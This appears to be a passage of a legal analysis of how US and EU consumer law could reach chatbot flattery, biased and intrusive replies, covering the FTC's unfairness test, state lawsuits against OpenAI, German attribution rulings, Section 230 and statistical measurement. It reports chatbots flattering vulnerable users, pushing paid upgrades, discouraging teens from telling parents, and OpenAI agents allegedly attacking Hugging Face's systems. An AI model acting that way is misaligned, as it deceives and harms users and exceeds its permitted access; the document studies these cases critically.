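The most far-reaching objection is that the policy would violate the US Constitution's protection of free speech. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), three groups that campaign on digital rights, ask the FTC to withdraw the policy. They argue that developers exercise editorial judgment when they choose training data, reward some replies over others and write the model's instructions. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court held that social networks engage in protected expression when they select and arrange posts. The groups believe the same protection extends to a model and its replies.

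They compare the proposal to a federal agency telling newspapers to stop putting an undisclosed ideology ahead of accuracy or print a prominent disclaimer. Few people would call that consumer protection. They also consider the disclosure option compelled speech, since a company would have to say that it had put ideology ahead of accuracy. In their view, Section 5 covers claims about products but not the content of expressive products. Under that reading, the FTC could bring a case over false advertising for a chatbot but not over the chatbot's praise for a business plan.

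Arnold & Porter expects the FTC to reply that it targets misleading commercial statements, which the First Amendment does not protect. This argument works well for advertising and has some force for the biased reply, which promotes a product that the chatbot's provider sells. It is weaker for the reply praising the woman's plan, because that reply does not offer her anything for sale. Penalizing it would come closer to policing bad advice in general.

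The groups' argument is harder to apply to unintended replies, however, because editorial protection depends on someone having made an expressive choice. Sayyed points to Justice Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody*, in which she left open whether a person with First Amendment rights has made such a choice when a platform delegates it to a language model. A provider that says nobody chose the flattery will find it hard to claim it as editorial judgment. Inserra and colleagues call OpenAI's decision to make GPT-4o less flattering a "subjective editorial decision". That may be true of the correction, but it does not follow that the earlier, accidental flattery was also editorial.

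The three groups also argue that users have their own right to receive information, whoever or whatever produces it. This argument does not depend on the provider's choices. It is a good reason not to let an agency suppress replies it dislikes, but a weaker reason to leave people uninformed about a conflict of interest, since disclosure only adds information.

The Supreme Court's 1985 decision in *Zauderer* generally allows the government to require companies to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about what they sell. The name of the company that makes a recommended assistant is that kind of information, so a rule requiring chatbots to disclose it would be much easier to defend against a First Amendment challenge than a rule about ideological aims.

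The groups suggest some factual disclosures that might survive a constitutional challenge, including the system prompt, and cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants supported some transparency about system prompts. Disclosing the prompt would expose a hidden instruction to promote the provider's products, but not a tendency the model acquired in training. Test results would be more useful for revealing such a tendency. The groups think today's benchmarks are too unreliable to justify a legal duty to publish the results, but they accept that a company could use them to support its existing advertising claims.

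## Unfairness under Section 5 and state consumer law

Section 5 also prohibits unfair practices, and a practice can be unfair even if it misleads nobody. The FTC would not have to show that a chatbot's praise for a business plan is false, or that the provider promised frank advice. But it would have to show substantial harm, which is often difficult with flattery.

### The three-part test

Congress narrowed the FTC's power over unfair practices after a political fight. In 1978 the agency proposed limits on television advertising of sugary foods to children. The *Washington Post* mocked the plan as the work of a "national nanny", and Congress curbed the agency, as Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) recounts. The FTC adopted a stricter test in a 1980 policy statement, and in 1994 Congress wrote the core of it into the statute as Section 5(n). The FTC may now call a practice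 unfair only if three conditions hold:

1. The practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers.
2. Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves.
3. Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it.

None of these conditions refers to the company's intent or knowledge. *FTC v. Neovi* (2010) concerned a website that fraudsters used to create checks on other people's bank accounts. The appeals court held that the FTC did not have to prove the company knew of the harm, which was a predictable consequence of how the service worked. Flattery has been a predictable consequence of training chatbots on user ratings at least since OpenAI explained its April 2025 update.

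Fault may still matter for another reason. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), about a medical laboratory's poor data security, a different appeals court wrote that an unfair practice must also violate an established legal standard. It assumed that the FTC was relying on negligence law. In Alabama, Florida and Georgia, which that court covers, a provider that tested its chatbot carefully could therefore argue that the flattery it failed to remove is not unfair.

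### Money, dependence and lost time

The woman with the DVD rental shop may lose her subscription fees and her savings. Unlike the UCPD and the deception test, Section 5(n) does not require the harmful decision to concern the provider's product, so her lost savings can count as injury. The FTC would have to prove that the praise affected her decision, since she liked the plan before she asked.

Small losses can add up to a substantial injury. The pest control company Orkin raised annual fees that its contracts had fixed. More than 200,000 customers each lost little but together paid over $7 million, and in 1988 an appeals court agreed that this was unfair. If a chatbot's flattery persuaded 1% of a million free users to buy a $20 monthly subscription they would otherwise have declined, those users would together pay $200,000 a month. Their injury would be that sum minus whatever the service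 is worth to them.

Emotional harm is harder to bring under the test. Under the 1980 statement, emotional impact will not ordinarily make a practice unfair, while risks to health and safety can. A chatbot that congratulates people on stopping their medication creates a health risk. A user who is only hurt to learn that the praise was empty has probably not suffered an injury that counts under the test.

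The FTC has sometimes gone further. In one of its two 2022 cases against Epic Games, the maker of the video game *Fortnite*, it alleged that switching on live voice and text chat by default for children and teenagers was unfair because strangers had bullied, threatened and harassed some of them. Epic settled, so no court decided whether such psychological harm was enough.

Dependence falls between hurt feelings and a health risk. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI treats it as a substantial harm and cites a four-week study in which people who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on chatbots. But loneliness may also lead people to chat more, so this correlation doesn't show how much harm the chatbot did. Evidence that dependence made people lose sleep or work, or pay medical bills, would be more persuasive. Lost time is also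 hard to count as harm. The court in *Neovi* counted the time victims spent recovering their money, but someone who enjoys a long conversation gets some benefit from that time.

It is uncertain whether the loss of privacy from the intrusive reply is an injury at all. In 2016 the FTC ruled in *LabMD* that exposing medical information was a substantial injury in itself, but the appeals court doubted this when it paused the agency's order. In 2024 a federal court in Idaho took a broader view of injury in a case about the location data broker Kochava. The injury is slight if the provider only stores the answer about someone's medicines, but greater if it uses the answer for advertising or lets it leak.

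Mufarrige (2026), the head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, is cautious about privacy harms. In *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium*, he called privacy "often a secondary characteristic" of a product, which buyers may not consider as they do price. He wants the agency to establish when harm from data practices outweighs the benefits, and one unnecessary question in a chat about the weather would be a weak first case.

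### Whether a user can avoid the harm

Courts consider whether consumers had reason to expect the harm and a practical way to avoid it. Chatbot users know they are talking to a machine, and they can close the app or ask someone else. The woman herself typed in a rent higher than her expected sales, so a provider could fairly say that she only had to compare the two numbers.

But people can know that a chatbot is a machine without knowing that it flatters them. Some may trust it more because a computer seems to have no motive to please them. Many participants in Shi and colleagues' study did not notice the flattery. Still, the FTC would probably struggle to show that this woman could not have avoided losing her savings. It would have a better case for users who could not check the advice themselves.

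Allan Brooks, whose story is in Florida's complaint, was such a user. He had not finished high school, and ChatGPT told him that his musings about mathematics were a major discovery. It also said he would need the paid version to develop the theory, and he upgraded at once. He took the obvious precaution of asking whether it was role-playing, but it assured him that it was not. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, examined the logs and found that ChatGPT had flattered Brooks in 91% of their communications.

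The 1980 statement's examples of practices that prevent free choice include undue influence over highly susceptible buyers, such as promoting fraudulent cures to cancer patients. This offers some support for protecting people in distress. A grieving user of a companion chatbot could count as highly susceptible.

A user can decline to answer the intrusive question, which gives the provider a stronger defense under Section 5 than under the GDPR. But users can't avoid uses of their answers that they don't know about, so the FTC would do better to challenge what the provider does with the data.

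### Weighing a warm manner

Most users like a friendly chatbot, and many benefit from its help. If the FTC weighed all of these benefits against the harm from flattery, the benefits would nearly always be greater. It would be fairer to compare the flattering version with a less flattering one that the provider could have offered, because users would keep most of the benefits with either. Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment suggests that users may prefer the less flattering version, although OpenAI's trial suggests the opposite.

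A franker model can also harm users. Suppose 1,000 people submit business plans, of which 200 are hopeless and 800 are sound. The flattering version warns 60 of the 200 people with hopeless plans. A franker one warns 180 of them, but it also wrongly discourages 40 people with sound plans. Whether the 120 extra warnings justify 40 abandoned businesses depends on how much each group stands to lose. A provider would need to have tested both versions to defend its choice with figures rather than speculation about the benefits.

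The FTC's current leaders give the benefits of AI great weight. Mufarrige explained that they dropped the order against the writing tool Rytr partly because the unfairness claim ignored AI's "obvious countervailing benefits". The complaint also lacked facts showing that injury was likely. The intrusive question is easier to condemn on the countervailing benefits element because, by definition, the task did not need it. Its main benefit is that some people enjoy the attention, which counts for more on a companion app.

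### The dark pattern cases

The FTC has used unfairness against dark patterns mostly where companies charged people without their consent. It often adds a claim under the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA), a 2010 statute that requires sellers of automatically renewing subscriptions to disclose the terms, obtain express informed consent and offer a simple way to stop the charges.

| Case | Alleged practice | Payment | Legal basis |
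|---|---|---|---|
| Epic Games (2022) | *Fortnite* players could buy items by pressing one wrong button, and children could spend without a parent's consent | $245 million in refunds | Unfairness |
| Vonage (2022) | Customers could sign up online but had to phone an agent to cancel | $100 million in refunds | Unfairness and ROSCA |
| Credit Karma (2022) | The site told users they were "pre-approved" for cards, and banks then rejected almost a third of those who applied | $3 million | Deception |
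| Amazon Prime (2025) | Amazon enrolled people without consent and made cancelling complex | $1.5 billion in refunds and a $1 billion penalty | Unfairness and ROSCA |
| Instacart (2025) | The company advertised "free delivery" falsely and did not clearly disclose the terms of its membership | $60 million in refunds | Deception and ROSCA |

In Epic's other case, which included the voice chat claim, the $275 million penalty was for breaching children's privacy rules. The FTC has continued to bring subscription cases. PYMNTS's *FTC Widens Subscription Crackdown With Sweeping Complaint Against Genesis Tech* (2026) describes a network of apps in which a $1.99 charge turned into $45 a month and a cancel button led nowhere.

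These cases would help against a chatbot that signs people up for a subscription they did not request or obstructs them when they try to cancel. ROSCA requires consent and a simple way to cancel, whatever caused the obstruction. The cases help much less with flattery, because the woman who buys the paid tier knows that she is buying it and what it costs.

### What internal documents added

Most of these companies had records showing they knew about the problem. The FTC alleged that Epic ignored more than a million complaints and repeated warnings from employees, and that it used internal tests to make the refund option harder to find. Credit Karma's A/B tests showed that "pre-approved" attracted more clicks than a more cautious phrase.

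Neither unfairness nor ROSCA required this knowledge for a violation, but the documents mattered as evidence. A company's own tests can prove that a screen confused people, and a file of complaints makes it hard to argue that customers could easily have avoided the charges. Embarrassing emails also encourage companies to settle. Without such records, the FTC would have to prove the same facts by experiment.

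The cases therefore support bringing a claim without proof of intent, but they give little guidance on winning one because most ended in settlements. One exception is a 2016 ruling that Amazon had unfairly billed parents for purchases their children made inside apps, but there too the court had internal messages as evidence.

A chatbot provider will usually have some records, since it keeps test results, user ratings and complaints. NJBIZ's *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms* reports roughly a dozen private lawsuits over psychological and other harms. Most allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. The release came a year before the update for which, by OpenAI's account, no tester explicitly flagged sycophancy. If documents confirm the warnings, OpenAI could not say the flattery was unexpected, though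 it could still say it never wanted the model to flatter users.

### The companion chatbot inquiry and the Replika complaint

In September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information about chatbots that act as companions to children and teenagers. The agency used Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study an industry without accusing anyone. It asked, among other things, how the companies test for harm and earn money from engagement. The answers could show what each company knew about its chatbot's tendencies, at least with minors. Mufarrige said in March 2026 that the study would make the industry more transparent "without depressing innovation in AI".

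In January 2025, three advocacy groups, the Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project, filed an FTC complaint against Luka, the maker of the companion chatbot Replika, which Italy later fined Luka over. Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, describes 67 pages of allegations, including fake testimonials, manipulative sales prompts and design choices that exploited vulnerable users. The FTC does not have to act on such a complaint. The allegations are also mainly about conduct that someone at Luka would have had to choose, such as publishing fake testimonials, but a plea to upgrade in the middle of an intimate conversation could come from a script or from the model.

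Mufarrige's speech suggests that the FTC is more likely to pursue false marketing and harm to children than flattery of adults. He objected to condemning a technology merely because someone could misuse it. In another case about advertising claims, the FTC (2026) finalized orders in August 2026 requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 for deceiving customers about an AI marketing service called "Active Listening".

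### The attorneys general's letter

State officials have addressed unintended replies far more directly. On 9 December 2025, a bipartisan group of Attorneys General (2025) wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* reports 42 signatories.

The letter calls sycophantic outputs dark patterns and cites DarkBench for the term. The officials acknowledge that relying too heavily on human feedback can make a model more sycophantic "in ways unintended by the developer", but still warn that companies may be breaking state laws by "allowing" such outputs to become widespread. They also warn that the duty to monitor and correct a model continues after its release.

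They also asked the companies to commit by 16 January 2026 to safeguards that included testing for sycophancy before release, recalling models that the company cannot fix, keeping a warning on the screen at all times and separating safety decisions from revenue decisions. Most of these demands describe what a careful company would do, so in practice the letter proposes a negligence standard.

The letter's definitions are very broad. A "delusional" output is any that is false or likely to mislead, which includes ordinary factual errors. The letter also has no legal force, but a provider that received it can hardly claim later that it was not warned about flattery.

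### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026 under the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act and other state law. The complaint describes sycophancy as a feature that OpenAI designed to draw users into longer conversations, regardless of truth or safety. Florida infers this purpose largely from the additional training data and subscriptions OpenAI stood to gain. That is weak evidence, because a company can profit from a tendency it did not plan, and OpenAI withdrew its most flattering update within days.

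Florida does not need to prove a purpose, though. Its complaint relies on a test, used by Florida courts and found in Section 5(n), under which a practice is unfair if it causes substantial, unavoidable and unjustified injury. It also cites an older, looser definition, which covers practices that offend public policy and are, for example, unethical or substantially injurious. The complaint calls the chatbot's friendly design "reckless" at best and "willful" at worst, which allows for a case without intent.

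The complaint also alleges that people often reveal details about their health, finances and relationships because ChatGPT prompts them to. It cites a Florida Atlantic University study in which about 32% of teenagers who used AI chatbots said one had asked them for uncomfortable personal information. The study is better evidence of how common intrusive replies are than a collection of incidents, but it does not show whether any company intended its chatbot to ask such questions.

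In September 2026, Florida requested a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails, according to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026). Clay Calvert of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, expects other plaintiffs to use Florida's suit as a playbook whether or not it succeeds (*Why Regulate Chatbots?*, 2026).

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed with separate suits in October. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that Arizona alleges ChatGPT encouraged teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discouraged them from telling their parents. The states argue that the harms were foreseeable and that OpenAI misled people about its safety testing. The foreseeability argument fits unintended replies better than Florida's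 claim of deliberate design, since a company can foresee a result without wanting it.

California makes a similar argument about behavior that nobody ordered. The state Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concerns an attack by OpenAI's experimental AI agents on the computer systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous.

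### How state statutes treat intent

Most state consumer laws are general enough to apply to chatbots without amendment. The privacy organization EPIC insists in *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* that no law exempts AI. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) opposes most new technology laws and, like EPIC, considers general-purpose law ready for AI. State statutes differ, however, in how much fault they require.

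| State | State of mind needed for a violation | Consequence for unintended flattery |
|---|---|---|
| California (Unfair Competition Law) | None | The provider's care is no defense in itself |
| Florida | None, though civil penalties require that the company knew or should have known | The state can seek an order without proving fault |
| Arizona | No intent to deceive, but for omissions an intent that others rely on them | Silence about flattery is harder to attack than a false claim of frankness |
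| Idaho | The company knew, or with due care should have known | A provider that skipped well-known tests is exposed |
| Kansas | Knowledge or reason to know for false claims, willfulness for omissions | As in Arizona, a false claim is easier to attack |
| Colorado | Knowledge or recklessness | A provider that never thought of flattery has a good defense |

The same chatbot could therefore break the law in California but not in Colorado. The gap has narrowed since the attorneys general sent their letter, because a company that ignores an explicit warning about a risk comes close to recklessness.

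### The companies' defenses

OpenAI answered the October suits by pointing to the protections it has built into ChatGPT for children, and said it would keep improving them. Its legal arguments are clearer in private lawsuits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University by a perpetrator who had consulted ChatGPT. There the company argues that it is not liable for a criminal's use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). Neither argument would much help a provider accused of unfair flattery, because the flattered user is the victim, no criminal comes between the provider and the user, and Florida's consumer statute covers services as well as goods.

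OpenAI also raises a First Amendment defense, which a widow in one of the cases disputes (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). That defense could apply to state-law claims as much as to Section 5 claims, and it has the same difficulty with replies that nobody chose to write.

According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI also argues that it could not have known what the shooter was planning and had no duty to warn anyone. Lack of knowledge is a serious defense when the harm depends on one person's hidden plans, but a much weaker one when the harm comes from a chatbot's general tendency to flatter, which its provider can measure.

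## Whose act a reply is, and when replies amount to a practice

A provider that can no longer rely on its lack of intent can still argue only that the reply was not its own act, or that one odd reply is not a practice.

### The reply as the provider's own conduct

The provider chose or trained the model, offers it to customers under its own name, earns money from the conversations and can change or withdraw the chatbot. All of this is true whether or not an employee saw the reply. Businesses have long been responsible for their staff on similar terms. If a shop assistant misleads a customer about a price, the owner is responsible even if they were away at the time.

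*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) extends this idea to software. Ayres and Balkin compare an AI program to an agent that has no intentions but can still cause harm, and the people and companies that use it to the agent's employer. They argue that nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human with a program. Some laws consider a person's state of mind, partly because people who fear punishment for honest mistakes may stop speaking freely, but a program has no such freedom to protect.

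Under their proposal, a chatbot's statement would lead to strict liability wherever a human's would. Where the law requires knowledge or purpose, they would instead ask whether the companies behind the chatbot took reasonable care, for example in choosing its training data and testing it. The provider would therefore have to answer for the chatbot's replies, but would not be liable for every bad one.

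In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada came close to arguing that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the chatbot told him he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying his ticket. A page linked in the same reply ruled out applications after travel. Air Canada denied liability for what its representatives say, "including a chatbot". The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages.

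The case is weaker support than its fame suggests. Moffatt had to prove negligence, and the tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care. The airline never explained what kind of chatbot it used. The conversation took place about three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so a person may well have written the chatbot's wrong answer.

In May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, ruled on chatbot replies that nobody had written. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW had brought the case over the website chatbot of a cosmetic clinic. On 3 April 2025 the chatbot answered three questions about the clinic's directors, who appear in public as "Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick". It called them specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, then in aesthetic medicine, then in aesthetic treatments, and each time offered to book an appointment. Neither man had trained as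 a specialist, and the last two specialist titles do not exist. The clinic said that the chatbot worked autonomously and that its training text had contained no such errors.

The court accepted that no human had decided on the individual answers, but held that they were still the clinic's conduct because the clinic had decided to use the chatbot and could set its limits. It compared the chatbot to a program that assembles contracts from customers' entries, which Germany's Federal Court of Justice had attributed to the company behind it in 2021. As evidence of control, the court noted that the clinic had easily stopped the false answers after the complaint by adding an instruction and a filter for the German word for a medical specialist.

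The ruling applies the German statute that implements the UCPD, so it bears directly on chatbots in the EU, although the court allowed an appeal. Its evidence that a provider controls its chatbot's replies is less convincing for flattery. A provider can filter out a job title, but flattery has no keyword to filter for, and instructing the chatbot to be frank may only reduce it. A provider's ability to withdraw a flattering version, as OpenAI did, is better evidence of control.

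Two other German courts reached similar results for different reasons. LG Hamburg (2025), a regional court, issued a preliminary injunction against xAI over a post on X in which its chatbot Grok claimed that the campaign group Campact relied heavily on federal money. The court held that xAI had made the statement its own by presenting it on an account it operated. LG München I (2026), a Munich court, considered Google AI summaries that linked two publishers to scams, partly by drawing connections that none of the cited websites made. It attributed the summaries to Google because only Google could influence the AI and its algorithms. The court did not require fault and rejected the defense that users could check the links.

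Oxford Law Blogs (2026) describes these rulings and one from Frankfurt as a convergence across different branches of German law. But the Hamburg and Munich rulings were preliminary, and both, like the Hamm ruling, concern false statements of fact. Because the publishers had complained, the Munich court also left open whether Google's duty to check a summary begins only with a complaint. When a chatbot praises a DVD rental shop in a private chat, nobody outside the chat is in a position to complain.

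The law can treat a chatbot as its provider's agent without recognizing it as a person. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) separate legal status from attribution and argue that attribution achieves the practical results people expect from AI personhood. Claims Journal (2026) reports that Delaware officials have nonetheless proposed corporate personhood for autonomously run firms. Something like Air Canada's argument could return if a chatbot's provider were such a firm and had little money of its own.

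### The user's prompt

Every reply also depends on what the user typed. Jess Miers of the industry group Chamber of Progress has argued that users should bear the responsibility because the output depends "entirely" on their instructions (GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI*). She has a point about a user who asks for a flattering wedding toast, but the woman who asked about her rental shop did not request a particular answer.

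An investigator can measure how much the prompt contributes by sending the same question to several chatbots. If one praises the plan in 77 of 100 conversations and another in 20, the prompt does not explain the difference. Leading questions matter more, because a user who writes "I know this is brilliant, right?" invites agreement. But the first question in the Hamm case was whether Rick and Nick were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, and the clinic was still held responsible for the chatbot's "yes". Ayres and Balkin would hold users liable for publishing a chatbot's false statements about others, but a flattered user has published nothing and bears the loss herself.

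### A model from another company

Agreeing that some person must answer for an AI system is easier than deciding which person. Techdirt makes this point about a 2026 appeals court ruling that a person, not the AI agent, "accesses" a computer under the federal hacking law. With chatbots, the choice is often between the developer that trained the model and a provider that built its service on that model.

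The clinic in the Hamm case said that an outside firm had developed, configured and trained its chatbot. This did not help the clinic, and it should not help other providers, because customers deal with the provider and may never learn whose model it uses. If each company could blame the next, the user would have nobody to hold responsible. A provider can recover its losses from the developer if their contract allows it.

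But a provider that rents a finished model cannot retrain it. Ayres and Balkin would therefore make each company's duty depend on its role. Applied to flattery, the division might look like this:

| Company | What it controls | Reasonable steps |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the original model | Training text and reward signals | Measure flattery, reduce it and tell business customers how much remains |
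| Firm that trains the model further | Example answers, ratings and written criteria | Check whether its changes made the flattery worse |
| Provider | Choice of model, system prompt, filters and sales messages | Test the finished chatbot on its users' typical questions, and switch models if necessary |

A provider that skips its own tests cannot rely on the developer's tests, because the provider's system prompt may have changed the result. A developer that hides bad test results deserves more of the blame, but authorities may find it harder to pursue that developer under the UCPD if it sells only to businesses. The FTC can pursue companies that supply others with the means to deceive, though its retreat in the Rytr case suggests it is reluctant to do so.

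A chatbot built on another company's model might give replies biased toward that company's products, which earns the chatbot's provider nothing. The provider could still be responsible under German law, which also covers conduct that benefits someone else's business. However, the EU court's ruling on the free newspaper with sponsored articles suggests that the provider would not be responsible.

### Section 230

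In the United States, a provider may also invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that generally protects online services from liability for what others post. The law bars courts from treating a service as the publisher or speaker of "information provided by another information content provider". The defense is available against the FTC too. In *FTC v. Accusearch* (2009), an appeals court considered the defense but rejected it because Accusearch had paid researchers to obtain the private telephone records its website sold.

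For chatbots, the dispute mainly concerns the word "another". The magazine Reason, which credits Section 230 with making the modern internet possible, regards the chatbot as the content provider. AI companies may answer that a chatbot only "remixes" what other people wrote in its training text. The Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* objects that this argument should fail if the false information had not appeared anywhere before. It also cites the law professor Eugene Volokh, who points out that people also rearrange familiar words when they speak. The woman's case also involves new information, since nobody had assessed her rent and sales figures before the chatbot did.

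So far, whether a platform keeps its immunity has depended on what its AI did. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* contrasts a California ruling that let X keep its immunity when it used generative AI to moderate posts with two rulings against Meta, whose AI had allegedly changed the text of advertisements. Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, describes the later ruling, *Bouck*, alongside *Suddeth*, in which Meta kept its immunity because the plaintiffs complained about algorithmic amplification. The *Bouck* plaintiffs still lost eventually, because federal securities law displaced their claims.

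By this reasoning, a chatbot that composes its own praise of a product is unlikely to qualify, while one that displays a stranger's review word for word is more likely to. A provider using another company's model could argue that the developer is the "other" content provider. But the statute's definition includes anyone responsible even "in part" for creating the information, and that will often include a provider that writes the system prompt.

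Section 230 helps companies most when it ends a lawsuit early, which has become harder. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) notes that courts are becoming more reluctant to apply it to generative AI at the first stage of a case. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, criticizes a Ninth Circuit ruling that bars companies denied this immunity from appealing immediately. A chatbot provider denied immunity would therefore have to defend the whole case or settle.

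### When one reply is enough

Once a reply counts as the provider's act, the laws differ on how many such acts a breach requires.

| Law | Can one reply be a breach? |
|---|---|
| UCPD, misleading practices | Yes, as *UPC Magyarország* shows |
| DSA, Article 25 | Probably not, since its wording suggests a recurring pattern |
| GDPR | Yes for one unlawful use of data, while the duty of data protection by design concerns the system |
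| Section 5, deception | In principle, since the statute says "acts or practices", but a case must serve the public interest |
| Section 5, unfairness | Rarely, because one reply seldom causes substantial injury |
| New York's ban on deceptive acts | Yes, if the conduct could affect consumers at large |

The Supreme Court applied the public interest requirement in *FTC v. Klesner* (1929), throwing out a case about two rival window shade shops because it was essentially a private quarrel. In *Oswego Laborers' Local 214 Pension Fund v. Marine Midland Bank* (1995), New York's highest court similarly excluded disputes unique to the parties, though it did not require repetition. A chatbot's reply may be unique in its wording, but it is more like a standard form than a private negotiation because the same model answers everyone.

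An authority can therefore define the provider's act narrowly, as giving one reply, or broadly, as running a model that tends to give such replies. Under the narrow definition, the authority needs only a screenshot, but the provider is held responsible for something close to chance. The broad act is easy to attribute to the provider, which plainly decided to run the model, but the authority needs statistics on how often the model gives such replies. The narrow definition is fair for biased replies that mislead people about a product, because companies are already responsible for a single clerk's mistake. Because one compliment proves little, the broad definition suits flattery better.

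### How to measure the effect of a reply

In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021), Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz measured the effect of interface patterns by experiment. They offered a large sample of Americans an identity theft protection plan that would cost money after a free period, and randomly assigned each participant to one of three versions of the offer. The participants did not know the plan was fictitious.

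| Version | What participants saw | Accepted the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Control | A plain choice between accepting and declining | 11.3% |
| Mild dark patterns | A recommended "accept" option, and extra steps with loaded wording for those who declined | 25.8% |
| Aggressive dark patterns | The same, plus pages of information with forced waits and a confusing final question | 41.9% |

Because each person was randomly assigned a version, the difference can be attributed to the screens without establishing what a designer intended. A similar trial for replies is harder to set up because a chatbot doesn't show everyone the same text. Researchers could collect flattering replies from the chatbot, have people confirm that they are flattering, and write neutral versions with the same facts. Participants with similar plans would then be randomly given a flattering or neutral reply, along with a real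 chance to buy the paid tier.

Comparing users who happened to receive praise with those who did not would be misleading, because someone excited about an idea may both draw more praise from the chatbot and be keener to pay for help with it. A provider could avoid this by randomly assigning users to two versions of its model, but the versions would have to differ in little besides flattery.

Asking a chatbot why it behaves as it does is not a reliable way to learn what its developers decided. The activist Robby Starbuck, who is suing Google, alleges that the company deliberately engineered bias against him into its model, and says the chatbot told him so. According to Claims Journal, the judge found it premature to rule this out on a motion to dismiss. At trial, the chatbot's statement should carry little weight, because a model can produce a plausible account of its own training without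 any information about its developers' decisions.

A trial shows the effect of a flattering reply, but an authority needs a random sample of real conversations to find out how often users get one. Benchmarks are a poor substitute, partly because their prompts are provocative. Kran and colleagues also took only one reply per prompt, at a temperature of 0, which captures a model's most likely reply rather than the mix that users see.

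### An invented example

Suppose an authority draws 2,000 conversations at random from a chatbot's logs, and an AI grader flags 60 of them for unwarranted praise. The rate is 3%. The usual formula gives the margin of error for a 95% interval:

1.96 × √(0.03 × 0.97 / 2,000) ≈ 0.0075

The grader would therefore probably flag between 2.25% and 3.75% of all conversations. If the chatbot has 10 million conversations a day, about 300,000 of them contain a reply the grader would flag.

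In a trial, 24% of people who received a flattering reply bought the paid tier, against 15% of those who received a neutral one. If real users react like the participants, and each of the 300,000 flagged conversations a day involves a different person who does not yet subscribe, that difference of 9 percentage points means the replies cause about 27,000 purchases a day. Sampling error in the rate of flagged conversations alone puts the figure between about 20,000 and 34,000. The trial had 1,000 people in each group, so the difference it measured could also plausibly be anywhere from 5.5 to 12.5 points.

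The grader's mistakes can matter more than either. If it wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless conversations and catches a share *s* of flattering ones, the true rate is:

true rate = (flagged rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

| Harmless conversations wrongly flagged | Flattering ones caught | True rate | Purchases a day due to flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 3.0% | 27,000 |
| 1% | 90% | 2.2% | 20,000 |
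| 2% | 90% | 1.1% | 10,000 |
| 3% | 90% | 0% | 0 |
| 0% | 60% | 5.0% | 45,000 |

If a grader wrongly flags 3% of harmless conversations, its false alarms could account for all 60 flags. Sampling more conversations would not fix this. The authority should have people read the flagged conversations, along with a random selection of the rest to see what the grader missed.

The result also depends on the baseline. Suppose the trial had two more groups, one that received a warning about the plan and one that received no assessment. In the table, the rate stays at 3%.

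| Flattery compared with | Share who buy in that group | Difference | Purchases a day due to flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| A warning | 10% | 14 points | 42,000 |
| A neutral reply | 15% | 9 points | 27,000 |
| No assessment | 21% | 3 points | 9,000 |

The same 60 flags could mean 3,400 purchases a day or 70,000, depending on the grader and the baseline. More data can settle how good the grader is, but choosing the baseline is a legal question. A neutral reply is the fairest baseline for most purposes, but a warning is better if the provider has promised frank criticism.

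The provider could still argue that a fault in 3% of conversations is too rare to be a practice, but most people in the sample were asking about recipes or homework. If only 80 of the 2,000 conversations included a request to assess a plan, and all 60 flagged replies came from those, the chatbot gave unwarranted praise in 75% of the conversations where someone asked for an assessment.

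## Where fault still matters in orders, fines and refunds

With figures like these, an authority could prove a breach without showing what anyone at the provider intended. Collecting money may be harder because, under many laws, an authority or court considers fault when deciding what a company must pay, even though fault is irrelevant to whether the company broke the rules.

In *UPC Magyarorszag* (2015), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that lack of intent did not excuse a Hungarian cable company, which the consumer authority had fined about €85. But the court allowed national authorities to consider intent, frequency and harm when they set the penalty.

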